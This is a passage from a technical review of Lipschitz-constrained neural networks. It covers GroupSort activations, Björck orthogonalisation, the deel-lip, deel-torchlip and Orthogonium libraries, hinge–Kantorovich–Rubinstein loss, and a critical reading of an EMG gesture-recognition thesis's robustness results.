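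A ReLU network with limited layer norms can represent such a function only if the boundary is flat. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) proved this in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* for networks with a single output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and elementwise, non-decreasing activations with slopes of at most 1. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear.

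The proof works backwards from the output. Let wᵢ be the last layer's weights and sᵢ the slopes of the activations just before it. The earlier layers can't lengthen the gradient, so its length is at most

√(Σᵢ wᵢ²sᵢ²) ≤ √(Σᵢ wᵢ²) ≤ 1.

For the length to be 1, sᵢ must equal 1 wherever wᵢ is not 0. Every neuron that affects the output is therefore always in its linear range, and the last two layers merge into one linear layer. The same argument applies to the earlier layers in turn, so the whole network reduces to one linear layer.

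For example, the two-neuron ReLU network for |x| has two layers, each with norm √2. Scaling both norms down to 1 changes the output to |x|/2, which halves every certificate.

Trained networks show a milder form of the same problem. Anil and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST with orthogonal weights and a Lipschitz limit of 10, then measured how fast each network's output changed with its input near the training images. The ReLU network reached a rate of only about 8. As they tightened the limit, more ReLUs stayed on for every training image, up to about 10%, and those units acted linearly on the training set.

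### Activations that sort

Anil and colleagues propose GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's neurons into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, it is also called MaxMin and outputs the larger value of each pair followed by the smaller. Sorting only rearranges the values, so at any given input GroupSort acts as a permutation matrix, which preserves the length of every vector and of every gradient passing back through it.

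With MaxMin, two linear layers of norm 1 can compute |x|. The first maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), and MaxMin turns this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). The last layer, with weights (1/√2, −1/√2), then returns |x|. The product bound is 1, which equals the Lipschitz constant of |x|.

The weights must preserve the gradient's length too. Anil and colleagues prove that if a norm-limited network has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, setting all the singular values of its weight matrices to 1 leaves its function unchanged. Orthogonal layers therefore exclude none of these functions. But they don't guarantee a gradient of length 1, because a layer with more outputs than inputs can have singular values of 1 and still lose part of the gradient during backpropagation.

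Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any scalar function with Lipschitz constant 1 as closely as desired. In their proof, they limit the largest absolute row sum of most layers instead of the spectral norm. They left open whether the result holds with spectral-norm limits, although in their experiments they found no function that such networks failed to approximate.

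### Björck iteration against spectral normalisation

Anil and colleagues measured how much of its allowed Lipschitz constant a network can use by training it to maximise the difference between its average scores on two sets of points. The largest difference any function with Lipschitz constant 1 can achieve is the Wasserstein distance between the sets. They chose sets for which this distance was 1 and the best function was a cone with slope 1 everywhere. A result of 0.6 therefore means the network reached 60% of the optimum.

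On this task, networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons fitted the cones better and needed fewer training steps with Björck iteration than with spectral normalisation. The learning rate was tuned separately for each method. This advantage grew with the number of input coordinates. However, the comparison measures training in steps rather than time, and each step takes longer with Björck iteration. The task also favours orthogonal weights, since its solution has a gradient of length 1 everywhere.

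The choice of activation also mattered. In another test with 512 input coordinates and three layers, ReLU reached 0.46, MaxMin 0.72 and sorting the whole layer 1.00. With seven layers, ReLU rose only to 0.49, while MaxMin rose to 0.88. Anil and colleagues report that networks that sort the whole layer are often harder to train on other tasks.

A more realistic experiment used real images and images from a trained generator. All networks had three layers of 720 neurons and the same objective. The true distance is unknown, but a network with Lipschitz constant 1 can't overestimate it on the images used, so a higher estimate is closer to the true value.

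| Activation | MNIST, spectral normalisation | MNIST, Björck | CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation | CIFAR-10, Björck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 | 1.62 | 2.08 |
| GroupSort, groups of 9 | 1.70 | 2.31 | 1.41 | 2.23 |

Björck iteration helped with every activation, and sorting helped with both constraints. The reported spreads are at most 0.07, well below these differences.

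None of these tasks is classification. Anil and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers against attacks that change every pixel by a limited amount, and MaxMin gave better clean accuracy and larger margins than ReLU. But those networks had limits on the row sums of their weights instead of orthogonal weights, so the result is evidence for sorting activations such as MaxMin, not for Björck iteration.

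### The formula and its starting condition

Björck iteration repeats

W ← W(I + ½Q), where Q = I − WᵀW.

Multiplying this out gives W ← 1.5W − 0.5WWᵀW, the form used in the previous section. Versions with more powers of Q need fewer rounds but more multiplications in each. The singular directions stay fixed, and every singular value σ becomes 1.5σ − 0.5σ³. Starting from 0.5, the values are:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
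|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular value | 0.5 | 0.6875 | 0.8688 | 0.9753 | 0.9991 | 0.999999 |

When a value is near 1, each round turns an error of e into about 1.5e², so the number of correct digits roughly doubles. Small values grow much more slowly.

Anil and colleagues give a sufficient condition for convergence, ‖WᵀW − I‖ < 1, which means that all singular values lie strictly between 0 and √2. (For a matrix with more columns than rows, the condition applies to WWᵀ.) Larger values can diverge. A singular value of 3, for example, becomes 4.5 − 13.5 = −9 after one iteration and then grows in magnitude without limit. Dividing the matrix by its spectral norm beforehand prevents this. A singular value of exactly 0 stays at 0 at every iteration, but this is rare in practice.

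### The polar factor as an exact projection

If W = UΣQᵀ is the singular value decomposition, the iteration converges to UQᵀ, the polar factor of W, which the previous section called the matrix sign. This is the exact projection of W onto the orthogonal matrices. By the inequality that section used for clipping, the squared Frobenius distance from W to any matrix with singular values of 1 is at least Σᵢ(σᵢ − 1)², and UQᵀ attains this bound.

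This projection differs from clipping because the constraint set is different. Clipping turns diag(3, 1, 0.5) into diag(1, 1, 0.5), at distance 2, while this projection gives the polar factor, which is the identity, at distance 2.06. The set of orthogonal matrices is also not convex. The average of the identity and its negative is the zero matrix, which is not orthogonal and is equally far from every orthogonal matrix of that size.

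A truncated Björck iteration is an approximate projection. Dividing diag(3, 1, 0.5) by its largest singular value gives diag(1, 0.333, 0.167). Three rounds of the iteration raise this to diag(1, 0.85, 0.52), and after seven rounds the smallest value is 0.9995. Rescaling doesn't change the polar factor, so it affects only how many rounds the iteration needs.

Stopping Björck iteration early weakens the signal but doesn't invalidate the certificate. Each round maps a singular value σ to 1.5σ − 0.5σ³, which, apart from rounding, has magnitude at most 1 for any σ between 0 and 2. The iteration also corrects a common fault of spectral normalisation, which is that the rescaled matrix can still have a norm slightly above 1. For example, one round reduces a singular value of 1.05 to 0.996.

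Anil and colleagues ran two or three rounds per forward pass during training and 15 or more at the end. Because they differentiated through the rounds, their method is the second way to impose a constraint described earlier, with Φ(θ) close to the polar factor of the free matrix θ.

Each round requires two full matrix multiplications. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and a batch of 128 inputs, one round takes about 16 times as much arithmetic as the layer's forward pass, and far more than a round of power iteration. Anil and colleagues measured 0.020 seconds for one round on a matrix of this size and 0.21 seconds for ten.

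### Parseval networks, an early version

Cisse and colleagues had proposed a weaker form of this idea in 2017 under the name Parseval networks. After each ordinary update, the trainer applies

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

once. With β = 0.5, this is one round of Björck iteration. But Anil and colleagues report that Parseval networks typically use a much smaller β, for example 0.0003. A singular value of 0.5 would then take about 8,300 updates to reach 0.99, even with no gradient pulling it elsewhere.

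The correction can also be too weak to hold singular values down. If each gradient step raises a singular value by 0.001, a correction with β = 0.0003 balances the gradient only when the value reaches about 1.72. With ten such layers, the product bound would exceed 200. Anil and colleagues observed weights far from orthogonal in their MNIST experiments, though the method still had a useful regularising effect. Certifying a Parseval network's predictions therefore requires measuring its norms after training.

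### What deel-lip and deel-torchlip compute

DEEL, a research programme run by French and Canadian institutes, publishes two open-source libraries for networks of this kind. deel-lip extends Keras and requires TensorFlow 2, while deel-torchlip extends PyTorch. In 2026, version 1.5.0 of deel-lip and version 1.0.4 of deel-torchlip were available on the Python Package Index.

Users sometimes take deel-lip for a package of spectral normalisation, partly because its main layers have names like SpectralDense. By default, though, a dense layer computes its weights in two steps:

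1. Power iteration estimates the spectral norm, and the layer divides its stored matrix by it.
2. Björck iteration raises the remaining singular values towards 1.

The PyTorch layer, SpectralLinear, does the same. DEEL's *Example and usage* describes it as roughly an ordinary linear layer with an orthogonal initial weight matrix, PyTorch's spectral normalisation and a Björck step.

Setting `eps_bjorck=None` in deel-lip turns off the second step and leaves only spectral normalisation. DEEL suggests this for adversarial robustness, where the network must be at most 1-Lipschitz but its gradient norm doesn't have to be 1 everywhere. The certificate is still valid without the second step, but the results of Anil and colleagues suggest that the certified radii may be smaller. Béthune and colleagues used both steps in their robustness experiments with deel-lip.

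Convolutions need a third step, in which the layer divides its output by an upper bound on the convolution's Lipschitz constant. SpectralConv2D reshapes the kernel into a matrix and makes that matrix orthogonal, but this doesn't limit the convolution's Lipschitz constant to 1. For example, a 3 by 3 single-channel kernel with all weights equal to ⅓ becomes a row of nine numbers with length 1, so its only singular value is 1. On an evenly grey image, however, the convolution adds nine values, each a third of the original brightness, so it multiplies the brightness by 3.

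This division keeps the certificate valid but can weaken the signal. A kernel with a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere also has a singular value of 1, and it only copies the image. A bound that depends only on the kernel's size has to cover both kernels, so it would be about 3, and dividing by it would shrink the copying layer's output to about a third of its input. The problem disappears when the stride equals the kernel's width, because each pixel then enters only one patch. In general, "orthogonal" in these layers describes the reshaped kernel, not the convolution.

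In deel-torchlip, the tolerances `eps_spectral` and `eps_bjorck` determine how long the iterations run, and both default to 0.001. deel-lip has the same two tolerances, along with `beta_bjorck` and maximum numbers of iterations. According to the release notes reproduced in Safety CLI's *deel-lip*, version 1.3.0 replaced the fixed counts `niter_spectral` and `niter_bjorck` with tolerances. Earlier versions of deel-torchlip used the same counts.

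Björck iteration stops when two successive results differ by less than the tolerance, which doesn't guarantee that the result is nearly orthogonal. A singular value of 0.001 grows by only 0.0005 in one round, so if all the others have converged, the iteration can stop while this one is still close to 0. Starting from an orthogonal matrix makes such small values less likely.

### Building and exporting a network

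A small classifier for MNIST in deel-torchlip looks like this:

```
model = torchlip.Sequential(
    torch.nn.Flatten(),
    torchlip.SpectralLinear(784, 256),
    torchlip.GroupSort2(),
    torchlip.SpectralLinear(256, 10),
    k_coef_lip=1.0,
)
```

The name MaxMin refers to two different activations. The MaxMin of Anil and colleagues is called `GroupSort2` in deel-torchlip. The library's own `MaxMin` turns each value x into the pair max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), which doubles the number of channels.

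Every other layer must respect the limit too. Flattening and ReLU are safe, but several standard PyTorch layers need replacements:

| Standard layer | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and convolutional layers | Nothing limits their weights | SpectralLinear, SpectralConv2d |
| Batch normalisation | Divides by a standard deviation that may be small | BatchCentering, which only subtracts a mean |
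| Layer normalisation | The same, for each input separately | LayerCentering |
| Shortcut connection | The constants of the two branches add up | LipResidual, which learns a mixture of the branches |
| Average pooling | Weakens the signal | ScaledAvgPool2d, ScaledL2NormPool2d |
| Dropout | Enlarges the surviving values during training | None |

DEEL lists average pooling among the layers that are not 1-Lipschitz, but if the windows don't overlap, it stays within the bound and only shrinks the signal more than necessary. Averaging four pixels has a Lipschitz constant of ½, so the scaled version multiplies the result by 2 to bring the constant to 1. DEEL lists max-pooling as 1-Lipschitz, which is true only if the windows don't overlap. With 3-by-3 windows and a stride of 2, one pixel can be the maximum of four windows at once, so the constant can reach 2.

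FrobeniusLinear, a faster layer meant for networks with a single output, by default scales each output neuron's weights to length 1 separately. With ten classes, each score then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but the vector of scores may have a larger one. A perturbation δ can therefore shrink the gap between two scores by up to 2‖δ‖ instead of √2‖δ‖, so a gap of 0.5 certifies a radius of 0.25, not 0.354.

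The user can limit the whole network's Lipschitz constant to L by setting `k_coef_lip` in the Sequential container, which gives each of its n layers a limit of L^(1/n). With L = 8 and three layers, each layer's limit is 2. DEEL warns that the more general Model class in deel-lip, which allows branches, can't set a global limit, because Lipschitz constants multiply only along a chain of layers. Inheriting from the library's base class for Lipschitz layers doesn't guarantee that a new layer is Lipschitz-constrained, so anyone who writes one has to prove its bound.

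After training, `vanilla_export` replaces the special layers with ordinary ones that contain the final weights. The exported network makes the same predictions with no extra computation, but further training would break the constraint because ordinary layers don't enforce it. In deel-lip, `condense` writes the final weights into the layer but keeps it as a Lipschitz layer.

### The hinge–Kantorovich–Rubinstein loss

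DEEL built deel-lip to support a loss by Serrurier and colleagues called hinge–Kantorovich–Rubinstein, or HKR. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, Béthune and colleagues write it as

loss = −y·f(x) + α·max(0, m − y·f(x)).

The product y·f(x) is the certified radius if the prediction is correct and minus that radius if it is wrong. The first term, named after Kantorovich and Rubinstein, rewards a large average of this signed radius. The second, a hinge term with weight α, penalises every example whose signed radius is below the margin m.

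Without the hinge term, training can end in a poor classifier. Suppose that inputs are points on a line and the two classes alternate:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Share of its class | 40% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 40% |

A zigzag function that alternates between −0.5 and 0.5 classifies every point correctly with a radius of 0.5. The straight line f(x) = x − 2.5 is right only 70% of the time, but its average signed radius is 0.7, so it has the lower loss when α = 0. Béthune and colleagues prove that for some pairs of completely separate classes, every function that minimises the first term alone has an error rate close to 50%.

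Whether the hinge term corrects this depends on the margin as well as on α:

| Margin m | Zigzag has the lower loss when |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | α > ⅓ |
| 1 | α > ½ |
| 2 | Never |

With a margin of 2, the hinge term is 1.5 for both functions, because the zigzag falls short of the margin everywhere and the line falls far short of it at a few points. No value of α can therefore give the accurate classifier a lower loss than the other. The margin should be close to a radius that the data allow. Here, neighbouring points of different classes are 1 apart, so a classifier that gets every point right can't certify a radius above 0.5 at all of them.

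The current libraries restrict α to values between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves only the first term and 1 only the hinge. If the loss is a weighted average of the two, α = 10 in the formula above corresponds to 10/11, or about 0.91. The example code in DEEL's usage guide still passes `alpha=10`, which is outside the documented range.

### Temperature

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, offers a similar control. For two classes it is

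loss = log(1 + exp(−τ·y·f(x))),

where τ is the temperature and normally equals 1. (Here a higher temperature multiplies the scores, whereas in many other texts it divides them.) The temperature determines which examples influence training. With τ = 1, an example that already has a radius of 0.5 pulls on the network 76% as strongly as one on the decision boundary. With τ = 10, it pulls only 1.3% as strongly, so training concentrates on examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

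An unconstrained network can produce the same effect by enlarging its weights. In an MNIST experiment by Béthune and colleagues, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while accuracy stayed at about 99%. A 1-Lipschitz network can't enlarge its scores this way, so much of its training at the default temperature widens radii that are already large. As τ approaches 0, cross-entropy behaves like the first term of HKR and carries the same risk to accuracy.

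deel-torchlip provides the temperature as a parameter of `TauCrossEntropyLoss`. The temperature also affects overfitting. When Béthune and colleagues trained on between 2% and 100% of CIFAR-10, networks with a low τ performed almost equally well on training and new images but reached a lower ceiling. Higher values of τ needed more data to close the gap.

### Does the loss matter more than the constraint?

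Béthune and colleagues argue that researchers have blamed the Lipschitz constraint for drops in accuracy caused by a badly tuned loss function. They note that if an ordinary network g has Lipschitz constant L, then g/L has constant 1 and predicts the same class as g for every input. The constraint therefore doesn't rule out any classifier, however complicated its decision boundary.

They support this with three experiments. A 1-Lipschitz network learned the outline of a Koch snowflake, a shape with an almost fractal edge. Another fitted CIFAR-100 with randomly assigned labels to 99.96% accuracy. With a well-chosen temperature or margin, a small convolutional network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 without shortcut connections, batch normalisation or dropout. When they varied the settings of cross-entropy, hinge and HKR losses on one small architecture with 0.4 million weights,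 the results lay along a curve from accurate networks with small radii to less accurate ones with large radii.

The argument holds for clean accuracy but proves little about certified accuracy. Rescaling the scores does not change the certified radii, so g/L has the same radii as g, and these are tiny for an ordinary network. The experiment with random labels has the same limitation, because it shows that a constrained network can memorise but not that it can do so with a useful margin.

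The CIFAR-10 curve varies the loss while keeping the architecture and constraint fixed, so it can't show whether the loss matters more than they do. The experiment by Anil and colleagues with real and generated images keeps the objective fixed, using the first term of HKR, and varies the architecture and constraint. With MaxMin, replacing spectral normalisation with Björck iteration raised the result from 1.36 to 2.16 on MNIST and from 1.62 to 2.08 on CIFAR-10. Changing the constraint alone can therefore greatly change the average signed radius.

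The two sets of results are compatible. For a given architecture and constraint, the loss determines the balance between accuracy and robustness, while a better constraint or activation can improve the trade-off itself. Comparing two constraints at a single temperature or margin can therefore be misleading, because each may need a different value. A fair comparison requires tuning the loss separately for each constraint and measuring accuracy at the same certified radius.

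Béthune and colleagues also claim that users can make 1-Lipschitz networks of any size without risking overfitting, as long as they choose the margin well. They base this on a limit on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. The limit doesn't depend on the network's size, but it grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates. For images with 3,072 colour values and a margin of 0.141, their formula gives a value above 10⁶⁰⁰⁰, which is too large to be useful for a training set of 50,000 images.

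### Orthogonium

Some of the people behind deel-lip have since built a second PyTorch library. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonium*, collected methods that had been scattered across many research repositories. Its dense layer offers five ways to obtain an orthogonal matrix:

- Björck iteration, which approximates the polar factor;
- QR decomposition, which makes the columns orthogonal one after another;
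- a Cholesky decomposition, which does the same for the rows;
- the Cayley transform, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹;
- the matrix exponential of A.

In the last two, A is a matrix with Aᵀ = −A, at least for square layers.

Only Björck iteration approximates the nearest orthogonal matrix, which is the polar factor. For [[1, 1], [0, 1]], the polar factor is at a Frobenius distance of 0.73, the Cholesky result at 0.87 and the QR result, which is the identity, at 1. This difference would matter for a projection after each update. It matters less here because the layer computes its orthogonal weights in the forward pass and the gradients account for that computation. The choice of method then depends on speed, numerical stability and which orthogonal matrices the method can produce. The matrix exponential, for example, can produce rotations but not reflections.

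Convolutions are the main reason to use Orthogonium. Its default layer, AOC, builds the kernel from small orthogonal pieces, which makes the convolution itself orthogonal and not just the reshaped kernel. It supports strides, transposed convolutions, gaps between kernel entries (dilation) and separate groups of channels. deel-torchlip's convolutions allow strides but require dilation and groups to be 1. For users who prefer faster training to exact orthogonality, Orthogonium also has layers that are at most 1-Lipschitz. It also includes sorting activations, centring layers and several kinds of shortcut connection.

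Boissin and colleagues measured AOC on ImageNet with batches of 256 images and report that it takes at most 1.13 times as long as an ordinary convolution. They did not compare it with deel-torchlip in this measurement. The relative overhead should be larger for smaller batches, because the layer builds its kernel once per update whatever the batch size. If building the kernel accounts for the whole 13%, a batch of 32 would take about twice as long as with ordinary layers. Boissin and colleagues add that training for certified robustness usually needs more passes through the data, which the 13% does not include.

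### Choosing a library

| | deel-lip | deel-torchlip | Orthogonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Keras | PyTorch | PyTorch |
| Dense layers | Björck | Björck | Five methods |
| Default convolution | Orthogonal reshaped kernel, then division by a bound | The same | Orthogonal convolution |
| HKR loss | Yes | Yes | Not among its described features |

deel-lip is the natural choice for a project that already uses Keras. It also has built-in measures of average certified radius and certified accuracy, and it was the library in the comparison with ABBA networks in the next section. deel-torchlip suits dense networks and small convolutional ones in PyTorch, especially for a user who wants HKR or a temperature parameter without writing the loss.

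Orthogonium is the better starting point for deeper convolutional networks, larger images or architectures with grouped convolutions, because its convolutions don't lose signal through scaling by a general bound. Its layers are ordinary PyTorch modules, so a user can combine them with the losses from deel-torchlip. Networks with nonnegative weights need a different tool, because making a matrix orthogonal generally introduces negative entries.

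## Exact and approximate projection compared on small networks

With nonnegative weights, the norm of the product of the weight matrices is a valid Lipschitz bound, so it can be limited directly during training. *EMG-Based Automatic Gesture Recognition Using Lipschitz-Regularized Neural Networks* (Neacșu, Pesquet and Burileanu, 2024) uses this to train small networks that recognise hand gestures. The summary of Neacșu's 2023 doctoral thesis, which includes this work, compares exact and approximate projection under three constraint sets.

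Electrodes on the forearm record the electrical activity of the muscles, and the network's task is to classify the hand gesture from these signals. The thesis uses four public datasets, with 7, 13, 24 and 53 gestures. An armband with eight electrodes recorded the first three, and a system with ten electrodes recorded the last. A program cuts each channel into overlapping windows of 250 milliseconds and computes eight numbers for each window, such as the average size of the signal and how often it crosses zero. The network therefore has 64 inputs, or 80 for the 53-gesture dataset.

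The networks are tiny by current standards. The one in Neacșu's 2019 master's thesis had six hidden layers of 128, 128, 128, 64, 32 and 16 ReLUs, and about 52,000 weights. Without constraints, it classified seven gestures with 99.78% accuracy, but its Lipschitz bound was about 1.6 billion.

### Lipschitz constants at equal accuracy

For each constraint and type of projection, Neacșu reports the Lipschitz constant of networks at five levels of accuracy. These are the results for seven gestures:

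| Constraint | Projection | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of each layer | Approximate | 19.5 | 37.5 | 68.3 | 3.5 × 10⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁸ |
| Norm of each layer | Exact | 0.66 | 13.47 | 74.16 | 1.04 × 10³ | 1.39 × 10⁵ |
| Product of the norms | Approximate | 0.71 | 1.84 | 3.42 | 6.87 | 11.60 |
| Product of the norms | Exact | 0.70 | 1.35 | 3.41 | 6.79 | 11.20 |
| Norm of the product | Approximate | 0.44 | 1.79 | 2.93 | 4.85 | 5.68 |
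| Norm of the product | Exact | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The thesis summary defines only the norm of the product, so the other two labels are an inference from Neacșu's 2019 thesis, which defined all three sets. The later notation fits those definitions. One of the undefined sets has no index for the training step, as expected for a fixed limit on each layer, while the other has one, as expected for a limit that depends on the current norms of the other layers. The numbers also fit, because limits on separate layers multiply with depth.

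The datasets with more gestures show a similar pattern. Each cell below gives the constant with approximate projection and then with exact projection, at the highest accuracy reported:

| Gestures | Accuracy | Norm of each layer | Product of the norms | Norm of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | 3.5 × 10⁸ → 1.39 × 10⁵ | 11.60 → 11.20 | 5.68 → 0.95 |
| 13 | 95% | 1.21 × 10¹¹ → 2.31 × 10⁸ | 12.02 → 11.92 | 5.78 → 1.25 |
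| 24 | 85% | 2.14 × 10¹¹ → 4.63 × 10⁸ | 20.14 → 19.69 | 6.84 → 1.96 |
| 53 | 85% | 4.45 × 10¹¹ → 2.9 × 10⁹ | 22.16 → 20.16 | 8.23 → 3.88 |

The constrained seven-gesture network reaches 95% accuracy, compared with 99.78% for the unconstrained network, so it makes about 23 times as many errors. Neacșu's conclusion that tight constraints with exact projection secure robustness without sacrificing accuracy is therefore too strong for this network.

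### The constraint and the projection have separate effects

With seven gestures and 95% accuracy, limiting the norm of the product instead of the product of the norms halves the Lipschitz constant when the projection is approximate. Making the projection exact while still limiting the product of the norms lowers the constant by only 3%. Making both changes lowers it by a factor of 12, so limiting the norm of the product gives most of its benefit only with exact projection.

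A limit on the product of the layers' norms is easier to approximate than a limit on the norm of their product. With the other layers fixed, the first constraint limits only the norm of one matrix, W, so clipping and removing negative entries can come close to the exact projection, as in the earlier two-by-two example. Under the second constraint, ‖AWB‖ ≤ ρ, how large W can be in each direction depends on how the later layers A and the earlier layers B stretch that direction.

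Suppose A is the identity, B = diag(1, 0.1), the limit is 1 and a gradient step produces W = diag(1.2, 5). Only the first entry exceeds the limit, because B reduces the second from 5 to 0.5.

| Correction | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact projection | diag(1, 5) |
| Divide W by 1.2 | diag(1, 4.17) |
| Clip W to norm 1 | diag(1, 1) |

All three results satisfy the limit, but the corrections that take less computation also reduce the second entry, which was already allowed. This removes some of the freedom the constraint is meant to provide, and it can happen again after every update. The thesis summary doesn't specify which approximation Neacșu used for this set, so the example shows a likely cause, which may not be what happened in her networks.

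Exact projection reduces the Lipschitz constant by the largest factor when each layer is limited separately. For seven gestures at 95% accuracy, the factor is about 2,500, or about 3 per layer in a network with seven weight matrices. But both constants are far too large for a useful certificate at ordinary score gaps.

The approximate projection may have caused part of this difference. Neacșu's 2019 thesis describes the projection's two steps in both orders. In the two-by-two example, clipping first and then setting negative entries to zero left the norm 3.5% above the limit. The excess can be much larger in wide layers. A random 128 by 128 orthogonal matrix has norm 1, and setting its negative entries to zero raises the norm to about 4.5. During training the excess would usually be smaller, because each update changes the weights only a little. Clipping last can leave negative entries, and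 the norm of the product is then no longer a guaranteed bound.

The effect of the constraint is harder to explain. For ReLU networks with strictly positive weights, all three constraints allow the same functions. Rescaling the neurons of the network with a constant of 0.95 would therefore let it satisfy the same overall limit through its layer norms. The large constants in the upper rows must come from how training went, how the constants were calculated, or both.

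The thesis summary doesn't state which formula produced the constants in each row. If Neacșu used the product of the norms in some rows and the norm of the product in others, part of the difference between rows comes only from the looser bound. If each of the six joins between seven layers made the product of the norms 1.5 times too large, the total overestimate would be a factor of about 11, which is close to the ratio of 11.20 to 0.95.

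### How reliable the differences are

Exact projection gives the lower constant in 55 of the 60 comparisons in the thesis summary. The exceptions are:

| Gestures | Constraint | Accuracy | Exact | Approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Norm of each layer | 85% | 74.16 | 68.3 |
| 24 | Product of the norms | 80% | 10.58 | 10.17 |
| 53 | Product of the norms | 80% | 16.48 | 14.25 |
| 53 | Norm of the product | 65% | 1.56 | 1.22 |
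| 53 | Norm of the product | 70% | 2.08 | 1.80 |

An exact projection finds the nearest allowed weights after one update, but this doesn't guarantee the best network at the end of training. These reversals are therefore possible even if the algorithm worked perfectly. They may also be noise, since the table doesn't show the spread over repeated runs.

One pair of entries suggests that noise can change a single result by 30% or more. With exact projection and a limit on the product of the norms, the 53-gesture network has a constant of 2.83 at 65% accuracy and 2.18 at 70%. A network that reaches 70% has also passed 65%, so the lower accuracy should never need the larger constant. Noise of this size is enough to explain the reversal from 1.22 to 1.56, but the sixfold difference between 5.68 and 0.95 is much larger.

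Copying errors are also possible. The value 2.18 appears again in the same column for 24 gestures, and 112.3 appears in that column for both 13 and 24 gestures when the limits are on separate layers.

The results also come from one group. Neacșu, Pesquet and Burileanu had already published *Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off For Positively Weighted Neural Networks*, on the same kind of training, in 2020. *Conservative Subject Invariant EMG-based Gesture Recognition* (2026), by other researchers, cites the gesture study, but citing a result doesn't test it. An independent comparison with several runs per setting would take fairly little compute with networks this small.

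### A smaller constant does not always mean a larger safe radius

A Lipschitz constant at fixed accuracy is a poor measure of robustness, because dividing the last layer's weights and biases by 6 would lower the constant from 5.68 to 0.95 without changing any certified radius.

The table therefore shows what training achieved under each limit, not which network has the larger certified radii. The loss may have affected these results as much as the projection did, since a higher temperature could have let the approximate method reach 95% accuracy at a lower constant. Certified accuracy at several radii would be a fairer comparison.

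The certificate would also apply to the 64 features, not to the signal from the electrodes. In the 2019 thesis, two of the eight features per channel count zero crossings and changes in the sign of the slope. Such a count can jump by one after an arbitrarily small change in the signal, so no finite Lipschitz constant covers the whole path from electrode to gesture. The network's certificate also covers some feature changes that no muscle could produce. For example, two of the features are the mean and the sum of the signal's absolute values. In a window of 50 samples, the sum is always 50 times the mean, but an attacker who edits the features directly can change one without the other.

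The stated Lipschitz constants may also be invalid if the constrained networks kept batch normalisation, which the 2019 network applied after each layer. After training, batch normalisation multiplies each neuron's value by a fixed number, which may be greater than 1 or negative. The thesis calculates the constants from the weight matrices alone, so they would be valid only if those matrices included the multipliers.

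### Tests with attacks, noise and volunteers

Accuracy under attack doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so it can allow a fairer comparison. Neacșu attacked a constrained seven-gesture network with 92.95% clean accuracy and a Lipschitz constant of 0.87, and compared it with two conventionally trained networks. One had the best clean accuracy, 99.78%. The other had 92.99%, which makes it a useful control because it almost matches the constrained network.

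She used five attacks:

- The fast gradient sign method shifts every input by the same amount, in the direction that increases the loss.
- Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of this kind and keeps the total change within a limit.
- The Jacobian saliency map attack changes only a few influential inputs.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a very small change that causes an error.
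- Gradient matching comes from research on poisoning training data, which a Lipschitz bound doesn't prevent.

Neacșu concludes that controlling the Lipschitz constant made the classifier more robust. Her summary gives no accuracies under attack, so it doesn't show how large the benefit was or whether it held for all five attacks.

Another test added random noise to the raw signal before the features were computed, to imitate poor contact caused by hair or sweat. The noise came from a mixture of two Gaussian distributions, so some samples could be much noisier than the rest. This tests the whole system, including the features, but less severely than a deliberate attack. Neacșu also compared a constrained and an ordinary network on ten able-bodied volunteers and reports that the constrained one was more reliable, though the summary again gives no figures.

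Her experiments on removing noise from piano recordings do include numbers for attacks. They also avoid the scaling problem, because a network that must reproduce a clean signal can't shrink its outputs without making errors. She trained a five-layer network with seven different activation functions, each with and without constraints. These networks use complex numbers, and the constraints again allow a tight Lipschitz bound. Quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, where higher is better:

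| | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | 73 to 421 | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Average quality without an attack | 29.3 dB | 27.9 dB |
| Average quality under attack | 22.7 dB | 26.3 dB |

The constraint lowered quality by about 1.5 dB without an attack and raised it by about 3.6 dB under attack. The gain under attack ranged from 1.8 to 6.6 dB across the activation functions. The untreated noisy recordings scored 21 dB, so the attack removed most of the unconstrained networks' improvement over them. This is good evidence that the constraint itself can help a small network, but the experiment didn't compare exact and approximate projection.

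A tight limit can reduce performance much more than that. With a different network for the same kind of task, Neacșu measured 24.3 dB with a Lipschitz limit of 1, 29.0 dB with 5 and 33.8 dB with 10.

### Training time

Neacșu lists longer training time as one of the main limitations of the exact method. In her summary, she describes the approximate versions as significantly faster but gives no training times.

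In the 2019 thesis, projecting a 128 by 128 weight matrix took up to about 10,000 rounds to settle within a tolerance of 0.01. For seven gestures, each round decomposes only a 7 by 64 matrix, but even at 0.1 milliseconds per round, 10,000 rounds would take a second. Projecting seven layers at each of 1,000 updates would then take almost two hours.

Nonnegative weights are probably one reason the algorithm needs so many rounds, because products of positive matrices typically shrink some directions far more than others, which slows it down. Neacșu started each projection from the correction stored in the previous epoch (pass through the data), which saved time after the first three epochs.

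None of this slows down the finished network. In 2019, computing the features and predicting a gesture took 4.4 milliseconds in total.

### What the results imply for spectral normalisation

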